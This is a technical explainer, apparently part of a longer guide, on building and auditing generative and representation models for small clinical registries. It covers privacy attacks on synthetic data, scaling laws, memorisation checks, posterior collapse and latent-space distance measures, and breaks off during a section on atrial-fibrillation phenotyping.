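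These wins for deep models were tiny, however. TabDDPM led by 0.001 and TVAE by 0.014, and the heart-failure test set had only about 60 patients. If a third of them had the outcome, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.08 from the random selection of test patients. Repeating the run with new seeds does not capture that uncertainty, because the test patients stay the same. The results on small datasets are therefore a reason not to assume that SMOTE will win on a real registry, but only weak evidence that a deep model will.

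### The privacy cost of SMOTE

SMOTE scores well because its records stay close to real ones, but this also makes it leak information about patients. In a *membership-inference attack*, someone uses the synthetic records to try to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. Shrivastava's attack had an average AUC of 0.740 against SMOTE, meaning that it ranked a training record above an outside one about 74% of the time. The AUC was 0.567 for TabDDPM, 0.530 for TVAE and 0.504 for CTGAN, where 0.5 means no detectable leak.

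Even 0.740 probably understates the danger, because this attack only measured distances between records. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the geometry of SMOTE instead. Every SMOTE record lies on a straight line between two real patients, so a point where three or more such lines meet must be a real patient. Using only synthetic records, the attack reconstructed on average 85% of the real records in the rare class, and every record it reconstructed was real. When the common class was at least 20 times the size of the rare one, it reconstructed all the real records in the rare class. In the example registry the ratio is 19 to 1, so the 30 patients with the rare subtype would be the most exposed. The proof assumes continuous variables, and a registry with many categorical variables might be harder to attack.

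A hospital can still use SMOTE internally, for example to balance a training set, but should not release the records it generates as anonymous. Ganev and colleagues also warn that a new generator is not necessarily private just because its records lie further from real ones than SMOTE's do. *Differential privacy* provides formal protection by limiting how much any one record can affect the output. According to *Collaborative learning from distributed data with differentially private synthetic data*, it reduces the output's usefulness more when the dataset is small, because each patient has a larger effect on what the model learns.

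### What the benchmark leaves open

Shrivastava tested only yes-or-no outcomes, so his results do not show whether deep models are better for forecasting sequences, finding similar patients or defining subgroups. SMOTE does not produce a latent space, so it cannot replace a patient model for finding similar patients or defining subgroups.

Shrivastava also gave every method the same modest tuning budget and fixed the length of training. A larger budget might help the deep models, and so might a different batch size for CTGAN, since at 200 rows the search usually chose batches larger than the training set. But keeping the validation data at full size probably favoured the deep models, because even models trained on 200 rows had their settings chosen on far more data than a clinic with 200 patients would have.

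All three deep models date from 2022 or earlier. Newer generators first learn from many other tables (*pretraining*), partly because, as *TabGift* (2026) notes, models trained on one dataset at a time often perform worse when data are scarce. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026) compared the pretrained model TabPFN with five other generators on training sets of up to 500 rows, and none of the five outperformed it. The five did not include SMOTE, so the comparison does not show whether pretraining would overturn Shrivastava's result.

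### Scaling laws for event-sequence models

Researchers working on transformers for medical events have measured how much very large datasets help. They fit *scaling laws*, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the number of training tokens and the amount of computation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models*, were the first to do this for health records. They fixed a computing budget and trained models of different sizes until each had used it up. Within one budget, a small model can process many tokens and a large model only a few, and the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Repeating this with several budgets shows how the best number of parameters N and the best number of tokens D grow with computation C:

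N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

Waxler and colleagues used the same method for Comet, and Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*.

| Study | Patients | a | b | Best use of ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 267,773 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 3.8 times the parameters, 2.8 times the tokens |
| Waxler and colleagues | 118 million | 0.520 | 0.512 | 3.3 times the parameters, 3.3 times the tokens |
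| Sun and colleagues | over 5 million | 0.34 | 0.69 | 2.2 times the parameters, 4.9 times the tokens |

In each row, a and b add up to about 1 because computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. The split between a and b varies so much across datasets that a builder should not use one dataset's exponents for another.

Comet provides the best evidence for the value of scale. Its largest model, with a billion parameters, was trained on 151 billion tokens for about 11 passes. As the loss fell, clinical predictions improved on nearly every task that Waxler and colleagues tracked, and performance on most tasks had not levelled off.

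These laws describe how to use limited computation when data are plentiful, but most clinics are short of data rather than computation. Waxler and colleagues found the best ratio to be about 1,000 tokens per parameter. Applying that ratio to the example registry would be a misuse of the rule, since a builder with few patients can train on the same records many times. The registry has 3,200 visits, or 128,000 values if each visit records all 40 variables, so the ratio would allow a model with only 128 parameters.

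Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*. They trained more than 80 models on 10%, 25%, 50% or all of the records of 901,769 patients, and stopped training each one when its loss on separate validation patients no longer improved. In their standard setup, the loss fell as models grew, then rose as the larger ones overfitted. Among the sizes they tried, models with about 47 million parameters worked best for the three smaller amounts of data, and models with 144 million worked best for the full set.

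Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 people and found that the best size was only about 2 million parameters. The gap is probably due to how much each record contains. Delphi-2M received only the first occurrence of each diagnosis and a few lifestyle measures, while Gao and colleagues included drugs, laboratory tests and repeated diagnoses. The number of patients is therefore not enough to choose a model's size, so the builder has to try several.

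In Gao and colleagues' study, training on all the patients instead of 10% of them raised the average AUC for predicting seven diseases over five years from 0.723 to 0.752. With the full data, a model of 2.8 million parameters reached 0.748, so making it about fifty times larger added almost nothing.

### Whether scale solves the problem

A larger dataset can help with rare diseases if it includes more people who have them. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 1,180 of Comet's patients, but in only about four of Delphi-2M's. Pooling records across health systems may be the only way to get enough cases of a rare disease for a model to learn from.

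The total number of events is a poor guide to whether there are enough patients with a particular disease. Sun and colleagues had more than 9 billion tokens, but only 2,922 of the 1.5 million people in their kidney-cancer task had the disease. Halving the random error in any estimate about those patients would take four times as many cases, which would require a group of about 6 million people. In Gao and colleagues' data, about 0.15% of patients developed pancreatic cancer within five years. Their model's AUC for pancreatic cancer was 0.639, the lowest of the seven diseases, though this may also reflect how few early signs the disease gives. The same model reached 0.901 for prostate cancer, mostly because the disease occurs only in men.

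Rare outcomes are also hard for models that forecast by simulation. Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on six first-time diagnoses, each of which occurred in fewer than 1.5% of about 5,000 patients, or at most about 75 people. Comet had a higher AUC than the best conventional model on only one of the six, but it did better on all six by a measure that gives more weight to finding the few true cases. They simulated 60 futures per patient, so the smallest risk above zero that Comet could give was one in 60, or 1.7%, which is higher than the actual frequency of any of the six diagnoses. Running more simulations would allow smaller risk estimates but would not increase the number of patients with each disease.

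More events from the same patients help less than they seem to. Suppose a blood value has a correlation of ρ between any two visits by the same person. For estimating its average, m visits from each of n patients are worth

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. The 25 rare-subtype patients at hospital A have six visits each. With ρ = 0.5, their 150 visits are worth about 43 measurements. Doubling the number of visits to 300 would raise this only to about 46, and no number of visits could take it above 50. Extra visits are more valuable for learning how the disease changes over time, but they still describe the same 25 people.

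Adding data from elsewhere can improve a model's average performance without improving it for the group that needs the extra data. Sun and colleagues trained one model on a small set of American records repeated 60 times, and another with half of that training material replaced by records from Taiwan. With the Taiwanese records, the average AUC across 11 diseases in American patients rose from 0.910 to 0.912, but the AUC for kidney cancer, the rarest of the 11, fell from 0.861 to 0.838. With so few cases, the fall could be due to chance, but the average would have hidden it either way.

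### Drawing a learning curve

A *learning curve* plots a model's performance against the number of training patients. It gives a builder direct evidence about their own data, but only if the measure of performance is demanding. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?*, on a condition that causes long-lasting hives, concludes that 38 real patients are enough to generate a synthetic group of 150, because the synthetic patients did not differ significantly from real ones. That test is not demanding enough, because with 150 people in each group, a standard test would miss a difference between 50% and 66% about one time in five. The 150 synthetic patients also contain no more evidence about the disease than the 38 real ones.

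Shrivastava's and Gao and colleagues' designs can be adapted to a small registry. For relapse forecasts in the example registry, the steps would be:

1. Choose the measures that match the model's purpose, here AUC and calibration, and write down in advance how large an improvement would matter.
2. Divide the patients into five equal parts, balanced by hospital, subtype and relapse, keeping all of a person's visits together. Use each part once for testing and the other 480 patients for training. A single test set of 120 patients would contain only 12 relapses, which would give an AUC of 0.75 a 95% interval of about ±0.16. Testing on all 60 relapses in turn narrows this to about ±0.07.
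3. From each group of 480, draw subsets of 240, 120 and 60, each contained in the next larger one, and repeat the draw at least ten times. A subset of 60 will have about six relapses, so the result will depend heavily on which patients are in it.
4. Tune the model separately at each size, using only the patients in that subset, and train it with several random seeds. Tuning on the whole registry would make the small subsets look more adequate than they are.
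5. Run simple competitors on the same subsets. For forecasts, these should include a logistic regression. For synthetic patients, they should include SMOTE and a Gaussian copula, with real records as the ceiling.
6. Plot the average and the spread at each size, for all patients together and for each important group.

The builder can then fit a curve of the form

AUC(n) = A − B·n^(−c)

where A is the level that the model would approach with unlimited patients of the same kind. Suppose the average AUC is 0.62 with 60 patients, 0.68 with 120, 0.72 with 240 and 0.747 with 480. Each doubling adds about two-thirds as much as the one before. The fitted curve therefore predicts 0.764 with 960 patients and levels off at 0.80. Given an uncertainty of about ±0.07, this supports the view that a second registry of the same size would bring a modest gain. It does not establish the limit of 0.80, and predicting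 further than one doubling ahead would be unwise.

If performance is still improving as patients are added, more patients of the same kind should help. If it has levelled off too low, the builder needs better variables or a different model. If a simple model does equally well at every training-set size, there is little reason to use the deep model for that task.

A flat curve at a high level does not prove that the data are good enough, because the test patients come from the same hospitals and share any source effects, such as the false link between infections and other inpatient diagnoses.

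For the rare subtype, the four training sizes would contain about 3, 6, 12 and 24 patients, too few for a meaningful curve, so the builder can only look directly at the uncertainty, such as the 22% to 58% interval for the subtype's response rate. If that interval is too wide for the decision, narrowing it will take more patients with the subtype or assumptions from outside the registry.

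## Checking what a model trained on few patients has learned

A learning curve shows how well a model performs a task, but a model that performs well can still have serious faults. It may reproduce its training patients, fail to use its latent space, or generate each variable correctly but not the relations between them. All three faults are more likely with few patients, and each needs a separate check.

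### Memorisation

The example registry contains only 24,000 values (600 patients with 40 variables each), so a network with millions of parameters can store the records themselves. Storing them can also be the best way to lower the training loss. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical work showing that, with enough capacity, the diffusion model that best removes noise from its training records tends to generate those same records. Copying also becomes more likely with duplicated records, severe class imbalance and long training.

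The visible sign is synthetic patients who closely resemble particular real ones. Some resemblance is inevitable among people with the same disease, so the check needs a comparison with patients the model never saw. Suppose the builder trains on 480 of the registry's patients and holds out the other 120. After putting all variables on a common scale, the builder finds the nearest real record to each synthetic patient. If the generator copies nobody, that record will be a training record about 80% of the time, simply because 80% of the real patients are in the training set. If a share m of the synthetic patients are copies, the figure becomes

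m + 0.8(1 − m)

so a result of 90% would suggest that about half of them are copies.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, ran a similar check on diffusion models trained on four sets of 242 to 10,000 medical scans. For each training scan, they found the most similar held-out scan and set the threshold for a copy at the 95th percentile of those similarities. On average, the models had copied 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies. Two experts each judged 44 of 50 flagged X-rays to be real copies, though most differed from the original in small details.

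The number of synthetic scans affects the result, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance. Of the X-rays the model had never seen, the test wrongly flagged 5.9% with 10,000 synthetic images and 9.5% with 20,000. It flagged 32.6% of the training X-rays, far more than chance would explain. Copying increased with longer training in every dataset, so the check is worth running at several points during training.

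### Memorisation in health-record models

When a model continues a patient's history correctly, it may have stored that patient's record or learned how the disease usually develops. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) gave a model partial histories from MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, and checked the continuations for sensitive diagnoses. One history included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of continuations, which is a reasonable inference. Another described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations.

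Tonekaboni and colleagues test a prediction by changing a personal detail, such as age, and running the model again. If the prediction stays similar at nearby ages, it probably reflects a general pattern, but if it disappears after a small change, it may come from a single memorized record.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, used a cleaner test. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record before training a transformer on 228,508 patients. Because the label is random, a model can recover it only by memorising it. The AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out ones, which indicates weak memorisation. The AUC for training patients was already 0.549 when the validation loss was lowest, so stopping training then would not have prevented the memorisation.

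Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a second model to 1,000 patients, and the AUC for training patients was 1.000. This confirms that the test detects strong memorisation and that a model can memorise a thousand patients almost completely. It does not show that a smaller or more carefully trained model would memorise them.

The same test is possible on the example registry but would be less sensitive. With 480 labelled patients, chance alone could move the AUC by about 0.05 in either direction, so the test could miss memorisation as weak as the large model's.

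### The audit of intensive-care generators

Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026), in *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, used membership-inference attacks, like the one that worked against SMOTE, to test generators of intensive-care records. They trained four generators (adversarial, variational, diffusion and transformer) on up to 21,057 stays from MIMIC-IV. Each stay had nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, over 48 hours. When a generator was trained on more than 500 stays, no attack did better than chance. Below 500, some attacks succeeded, and the diffusion model was the most exposed. The attacks worked about as well with reference data from other hospitals as with data from the same hospital.

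An attack may fail because it is weak, so Zhumagambetov and colleagues also ran the attacks on the real training records instead of synthetic ones, which should make success easy. With more than 250 records, two attacks still failed, so their failure against the generators means little. A simple distance-based attack had an AUC of 0.98 with 500 records, so its failure against the generators is more informative.

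Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic records can count as anonymous under conditions like these, but they warn that the threshold of 500 may differ for other datasets and that attacks will improve. It is not a safe threshold in general, since Dar and colleagues found extensive copying with 10,000 X-rays.

An average AUC can also hide a serious risk to a few people. Suppose a generator trained on all 600 registry patients copies only the 30 with the rare subtype. An attack that always recognises those 30 and guesses about the other 570 has an AUC of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes an audit of medical AI models that measured each patient's risk separately, across seven kinds of dataset. Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, says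 standard evaluations can overlook serious risks to individuals, particularly those from underrepresented groups.

### Copying and forgetting rare patients

A generator that does not copy a rare patient may produce no patients of that kind. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, added an artificial mark to one chest X-ray, trained a diffusion model and counted copies of the marked image among 30,000 synthetic ones. The expected number of copies assumes that the model reproduces every training image equally often. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of realism that is lower when the synthetic images are statistically closer to the real test images.

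| Training images | Copies expected | Copies found | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 875 | 34.3 | 47 | 30.3 |
| 1,750 | 17.1 | 5 | 29.3 |
| 3,500 | 8.6 | 1 | 32.0 |
| 7,001 | 4.3 | 0 | 38.4 |
| 14,003 | 2.1 | 0 | 41.4 |
| 28,007 | 1.1 | 0 | 39.4 |

The model trained on 875 images copied the marked X-ray more often than expected. The model trained on 7,001 never produced the mark, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the mark appeared at its expected rate. At the two largest dataset sizes, the absence of the mark could easily be chance. The FID was better for the small datasets, where copying was worst. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models with fewer images also trained on each one more often, which probably added to the copying.

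Dombrowski and Kainz also put the same mark in 20 images and generated new images from text prompts. When the marked images had rare prompts, 195 synthetic images showed the mark, close to the 200 expected, but 180 of those were copies of training images. When the marked images shared a common prompt, no synthetic image showed the mark. If generators of patient records behave similarly, a request for the rare subtype might return copies of the 30 real patients, and a request that doesn't mention the subtype might return no patients who have it.

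### Posterior collapse

A variational autoencoder can also store too little about its patients. If the information in a latent dimension improves reconstruction by less than the KL penalty it adds, the loss is lower without that information. The encoder then gives every patient the same cloud in that dimension (μ = 0, σ = 1), and the decoder's output doesn't depend on it. This is called *posterior collapse* because the cloud approximates what statisticians call the posterior distribution.

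Training can easily lose a rare subtype in this way, because it averages the gain and the penalty over all patients. A code that fully reveals whether someone belongs to a group making up 5% of the registry has an average penalty per patient of at least β times

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.20

Almost all the benefit goes to the 30 patients with the subtype, so the code must raise the log probability of each of their records by about 4β. A single normally distributed variable would be enough if it differed in the subtype by about 2.8 standard deviations with β = 1, or about 5.6 with β = 4.

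A very flexible decoder can also cause collapse. If it predicts each visit from the visits before it, it may reconstruct most of a history without using z. Such a model can generate convincing synthetic patients, but its representations contain almost no information about the real ones, so it is useless for similar-patient search.

With a simpler decoder, a visible sign of collapse is that very different patients have nearly identical reconstructions. The builder can check directly by calculating the KL penalty in each dimension for every held-out patient, then averaging across patients. If a model with three dimensions has averages of 1.3, 0.4 and 0.002, the third dimension has collapsed. That is harmless if two dimensions are enough, but worrying if the first two do not separate patients who are known to differ.

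A positive penalty does not guarantee that a dimension is useful. If every patient has μ = 1 and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.5, yet the dimension is the same for all of them. The builder should therefore check that μ varies across patients, then swap representations between patients. If reconstruction does not get worse, the decoder is not using the representations.

The usual remedies are to lower β, to raise it gradually from zero during training, or to use a simpler decoder. A lower β makes memorisation more likely, so the distance check needs repeating afterwards.

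### Loss of joint structure

Posterior collapse can also destroy the relations between variables. Many decoders generate the variables independently once z is fixed, so any correlation between them has to come through z. Suppose 20% of the registry's patients have anaemia, 15% have kidney disease and 10% have both. A fully collapsed model of this type would still generate each condition at the right rate, so plots of one variable at a time would not reveal the problem, but it would generate both conditions together in only 3% of patients.

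Even when a model has not collapsed, joint patterns are harder to learn than single variables. The registry's 40 variables form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and fewer patients show a particular combination than show any one of its parts. Single items can also be hard to learn when they are rare. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that their model closely matched the overall frequencies of medical codes but generated too few of the rare ones.

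Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025), in *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*, found that two small sequence models, a transformer and an LSTM (an older type of network), lost joint structure, meaning how variables relate to one another. One dataset had monthly records of 8,916 people with HIV over 60 months. The other had hourly records of 3,910 people with acute hypotension (a sudden fall in blood pressure) over 48 hours. Each dataset had five variables, which for HIV included the amount of virus and the immune-cell count.

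Kuo and colleagues deleted visits at random to leave irregular gaps in each history, then trained the models on the first two-thirds and had them generate the final third. The longest possible gap was 10 or 35 months in the HIV data and 8 or 28 hours in the hypotension data, depending on the setting. Even with the longest gaps, each variable had a realistic distribution, but the models did not reliably reproduce the correlations between variables. A model with this fault could generate realistic virus levels and immune-cell counts but combine them wrongly in individual patients.

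The LSTM preserved some of the relations when the gaps were moderate, which supports Kuo and colleagues' emphasis on irregular sampling. But longer gaps also reduce the amount of data. With gaps of up to 35 months, a patient would keep only about three of the first 40 monthly visits, so the model had much less data as well as less regular data. Kuo and colleagues report no results for models trained on complete, regular visits, which would show how much of the failure the gaps caused.

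The models themselves may have been too limited. The LSTM had one layer with 64 units, the transformer had two layers, and both trained for only ten passes through the data. They also had to predict a later period than any they had trained on.

Sample size is a less likely explanation, because thousands of patients are enough to estimate the ten correlations among five variables. But Kuo and colleagues never varied the number of patients, so it remains possible. The HIV records also came from an earlier paper on generating synthetic data, so they were probably synthetic themselves.

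Separating these causes would require training a small and a larger model on, say, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 patients, with either regular or irregular visits but the same number of visits per patient. Five random seeds for each combination would make 60 runs, which is feasible for models this small.

For the example registry, the first check is to compare the correlations between variables in the synthetic patients with those in the 120 held-out patients. The correlation between two unrelated variables could differ by up to about 0.2 by chance, even between the 480 real training patients and the held-out ones. The builder should therefore generate 480 synthetic patients and check whether their correlations are further from the held-out patients' than the training patients' are.

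Correlations describe only pairs of variables, so the builder also needs subgroup tables, such as relapses by hospital and subtype. The rare subtype has just four relapses, so the table will show only large errors there.

### Scoring realism, usefulness and privacy separately

A model that scores best on one measure may score poorly on another, because these faults affect different scores. Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, 2026) trained variational, adversarial and diffusion models on 100 handwritten digits, 40 retinal scans and 110 abdominal scans. They measured realism mainly with FID, and usefulness by training a classifier on the synthetic images and testing it on real ones. To measure privacy, they trained each model with and without one unusual image and compared how likely the two versions were to generate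 something like it. They repeated the tests with differentially private training, which adds random noise.

On the retinal scans without added noise, the variational model had the most realistic images by FID (about 50, compared with about 100 for the other two models). But classifiers trained on any of the three models' images did little better than guessing, so a better FID did not ensure that the images were useful for training.

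On the digits, the adversarial model without added noise had severe mode collapse. Moderate noise worsened its FID from 50 to 62, but raised the classifier's accuracy from about 0.40 to 0.50 and reduced the privacy leak. Choosing the model by FID would therefore have selected the less useful and less private version.

Measures of realism can disagree. As Arroyo Galende and colleagues added more noise to the variational model's training, its FID rose from 28 to 169, indicating a severe loss of quality. But a measure based on differences between individual pixels improved slightly, because blurred images tend to have smaller pixel errors.

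A combined score would hide such conflicts, so the builder should report all three and set a minimum for each according to the intended use. For example, the privacy minimum can be lower for synthetic patients that never leave the hospital than for a public dataset. Distance checks also have to consider whether synthetic patients are closer to the training records than held-out patients are, or further away. If they are much further away, the model fits poorly, and the extra distance that makes the data appear private also makes them less useful.

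### Repeating the training

Retraining a model with a new random seed can change its results. Dombrowski and Kainz trained six sizes of model on 1,770 X-rays and counted how many copies of a marked image each one made. The largest, with 114 million parameters, made five copies, and the next, with 77 million, made nine. The other four, from largest to smallest, made none, one, none and none. The larger models probably copy more, but the difference between five and nine could be chance, and a second run might reverse it.

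Arroyo Galende and colleagues used three seeds for each setting, which leaves wide uncertainty. With three runs, a 95% interval for the average score extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side, compared with about 0.7 for ten runs. If three runs show no fault, the fault could still occur in up to 63% of runs, at the same confidence level. With ten clean runs, that limit falls to 26%.

The builder also has to retrain the model on different samples of patients, because changing only the random seed does not show how much the results depend on which patients happen to be in the registry. This matters especially for patient groups, which can change from one refit to the next. Random subsets of 80% of the patients are safer than the usual bootstrap, because the bootstrap draws some patients more than once and duplicated records encourage memorisation.

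Repeated runs show how reliable a training method is, but a hospital releases the output of one run. It should check that set of synthetic patients for copies of real ones before release, even if checks of every earlier run found none.

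## Checking whether patients the model calls similar are similar

Similar-patient search and subgrouping depend entirely on distances between representations. A model can reconstruct records well and preserve the relations between variables without copying any patient's record, yet still give a clinician a different list of similar patients each time it is retrained. The builder therefore has to choose how to calculate distance, measure how much the distances change when the model is retrained, and check whether clinicians agree that patients with a small distance between them are alike.

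### Three ways to measure distance

For two patients with representations z and z′, the usual choices are:

- *Euclidean distance*, √Σ(zₖ − z′ₖ)², is the length of the straight line between them.
- *Cosine similarity*, Σzₖz′ₖ / (√Σzₖ² · √Σz′ₖ²), compares their directions from the centre of the latent space and ignores how far out they are. It is 1 when the directions are the same.
- *Mahalanobis distance*, √((z − z′)ᵀS⁻¹(z − z′)), where S is the covariance matrix of all the representations, measures a difference relative to how much patients vary in that direction. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, this means dividing each difference by its dimension's standard deviation before calculating the Euclidean distance.

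Suppose patient P is at (1, 0), Q at (2.5, 0) and R at (1, 1). The representations have a standard deviation of 1 in the first dimension and 0.4 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated.

| Measure | P and Q | P and R | More similar to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.5 | 1.0 | R |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.71 | Q |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.5 | 2.5 | Q |

Cosine similarity ignores distance from the centre, so it treats P and Q as identical, which is a mistake if that distance reflects severity. It is also unreliable for patients near the centre, because a tiny change in the record can reverse their direction. *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity* (Kim and Dubin, 2026) uses the records (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 2) to show another problem. The first and third agree on two of their three values, but cosine similarity is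 higher between the first and second (0.894, against 0.745). Euclidean distance ranks them the same way, so switching to it does not settle whether an exact match on some variables should count for more than rough closeness on all of them.

After posterior collapse, Mahalanobis distance can give noise as much weight as real differences between patients. If the means in a collapsed dimension have a standard deviation of 0.04, a difference of 0.04 there counts as much as a difference of 1 in a useful dimension with a standard deviation of 1. The builder should remove collapsed dimensions before computing the distance.

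### Why the data do not fix latent distances

Training fits the probability of the records, p(x), which depends on the latent space only through the prior and the decoder. Suppose we move every latent position z to h(z) and change the decoder to undo the move first. Each patient's decoded record stays the same. If the move also preserves the prior, so that positions drawn from a standard normal distribution still follow one afterwards, p(x) stays the same too.

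Rotating the whole latent space about its centre is a move of this kind, and it is harmless because it leaves all three measures unchanged. A swirl also preserves the prior, but it changes which patients are near each other. For example, a swirl might turn each position about the centre by 90° for every unit of distance from it. If patients P, Q and R start at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), P is 1 unit from Q and 1.41 from R. The swirl moves them to (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (−1, 0), so P is now 2.24 from Q and still 1.41 from R. P's nearest neighbour has changed from Q to R, but the model fits the data just as well.

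In practice, retraining a variational autoencoder does not reproduce the same distances, even though training may favour some arrangements over others. It may do so because the model maximises only a lower bound on log p(x) and its encoder's clouds have to keep a simple shape. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model retrained on gene-activity data produced similar clusters each time, but the distances between them varied considerably.

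Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if all models that give the data the same distribution also give that quantity the same value. Syrota and colleagues proved that Euclidean distance in latent space can be identifiable only if the decoder maps the latent space onto a surface without curvature. Neural-network decoders generally produce curved surfaces, and much of their advantage over linear methods comes from that curvature.

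### Measuring distance through the decoder

The alternative is to measure how much the decoded record changes on the way from one patient to another. A small step Δz changes the decoder's output by about JΔz, where J is the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the latent dimensions. The length of the step is then

√(Δzᵀ JᵀJ Δz)

The matrix JᵀJ is called the *pullback metric* because it brings distances between records back into the latent space. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps. The shortest path between two patients is called a *geodesic*, and its length is the distance between them.

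Suppose moving from 0 to 1 along one latent dimension changes the predicted creatinine by 0.2 standard deviations, and moving from 1 to 2 changes it by 1.5. The two moves have the same Euclidean length, but their pullback lengths, which measure the change in the decoded output, are 0.2 and 1.5. A retrained model might stretch the first interval and squeeze the second, but if it learned the same distribution, the decoded changes across those intervals stay the same.

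Syrota and colleagues proved that geodesic distances are identifiable under mostly technical conditions. The one demanding condition is that no two latent positions decode to the same record. Diffusion models and some other generators meet this condition, but ordinary variational autoencoders may not.

A small dataset creates a further difficulty, because some regions of the latent space contain no patients. The decoder still produces an output there, and if that output happens to change little across the gap, two very different groups will seem close. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, address this by training several decoders with one encoder. The decoders tend to agree where there are many patients and to disagree where there are few. To measure a step, the method decodes its start with one randomly chosen decoder and its end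 with another. The expected squared length is then

‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + v₁ + v₂

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the decoders' average outputs at the two ends, and v₁ and v₂ are the total variances of their outputs. Disagreement lengthens a path, so the shortest path stays near real patients. When the method used the same decoder at both ends, paths did not follow the data as closely, probably because decoders trained on the same data understate their uncertainty. Since every step now adds variance, the result also depends on the number of steps, which the builder has to keep constant.

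The 2025 paper tested this approach with eight decoders, training each model 30 times with different seeds and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images. Geodesic distances varied less between runs, relative to their average, than Euclidean distances did. This was true both of a model of handwritten digits that met all the conditions and of an ordinary variational autoencoder trained on photographs of faces.

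These tests used large image collections and changed only the seed, so they provide little evidence about a small registry. The proof also assumes that the models have learned exactly the same distribution, but models trained on different samples of 480 patients will learn different ones. Measuring similarity through the decoder removes the arbitrary part of the disagreement between refits but leaves the part caused by having few patients.

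The builder must still decide how to scale the variables. Recording creatinine in µmol/L instead of mg/dL multiplies its values by about 88, which gives it more influence on the distance. Syrota and colleagues argue that units of measurement make this choice easier, but the example registry mixes blood values with symptom scores, which have no common unit. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) instead measures how much the decoder's output distribution changes, using the KL divergence for small steps. This puts all variables on one statistical scale, though that scale may not make clinical sense.

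Geodesics also take longer to compute, since each one requires its own search for the shortest path. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) reports that the calculation took 4 seconds with Euclidean distance in latent space, 30 seconds with distances between decoded samples and a minute with a KL-based version. The registry has 179,700 pairs of patients, so calculating every distance would take about 50 hours at one second per pair. If the latent space has at most three dimensions, the builder can cover it with a grid and use a standard shortest-path algorithm, which is much faster.

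### Few patients have close neighbours

Even a perfect distance measure cannot find similar patients who are not in the data. Imagine n patients spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions. To contain one patient on average, a smaller cube needs sides of about

n^(−1/d)

In ten dimensions, with 600 patients, the neighbourhood that holds a patient's nearest match covers about 53% of the range of every variable. With 6,000 patients it covers about 42%, which is only a fifth less. Halving the 53% would take 1,024 times as many patients.

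In three dimensions the figure for 600 patients is 0.12, which is one reason to search in a small latent space. But if the illness varies in more than three important ways, some of this closeness exists only because the model has discarded differences between patients.

The shortage is worst for rare patients. At most 29 of the 50 nearest neighbours of someone with the rare subtype can share it, so at least 21 will not. Suppose 40% of rare-subtype patients respond to a drug, compared with 70% of the rest. Even if the search found all 29, the estimated response rate would be about 53%.

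Returning only ten neighbours would avoid this, but if four of the ten responded, the 95% interval for the response rate would run from about 17% to 69%. A better rule is to set a maximum distance in advance and return every patient within it, even if there are none. The search should also show how many of the returned patients share the original patient's subtype and how far away they are.

### Refit stability in a study of atrial fibrillation

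Salman, Javvadi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retraining in their ATLAS-AF study, *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*. They took 13,967 hospital patients with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, from the MIMIC-IV database. They used a variational autoencoder to reduce 35 variables, including diagnoses, drugs and blood values, to ten latent dimensions. They then applied *k-means*, a standard clustering method, which assigned each patient's latent representation to the nearest of six centres and produced groups of 1,906 to 2,925 patients. They named each group after its most distinctive features, such as kidney disease or warfarin treatment.

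To compare two groupings of the same patients, they used the *adjusted Rand index*. It starts from the share of patient pairs on which the groupings agree, either by putting both patients in one group or by separating them. With six equal groups, two random groupings would agree on about 72% of pairs, so the index subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

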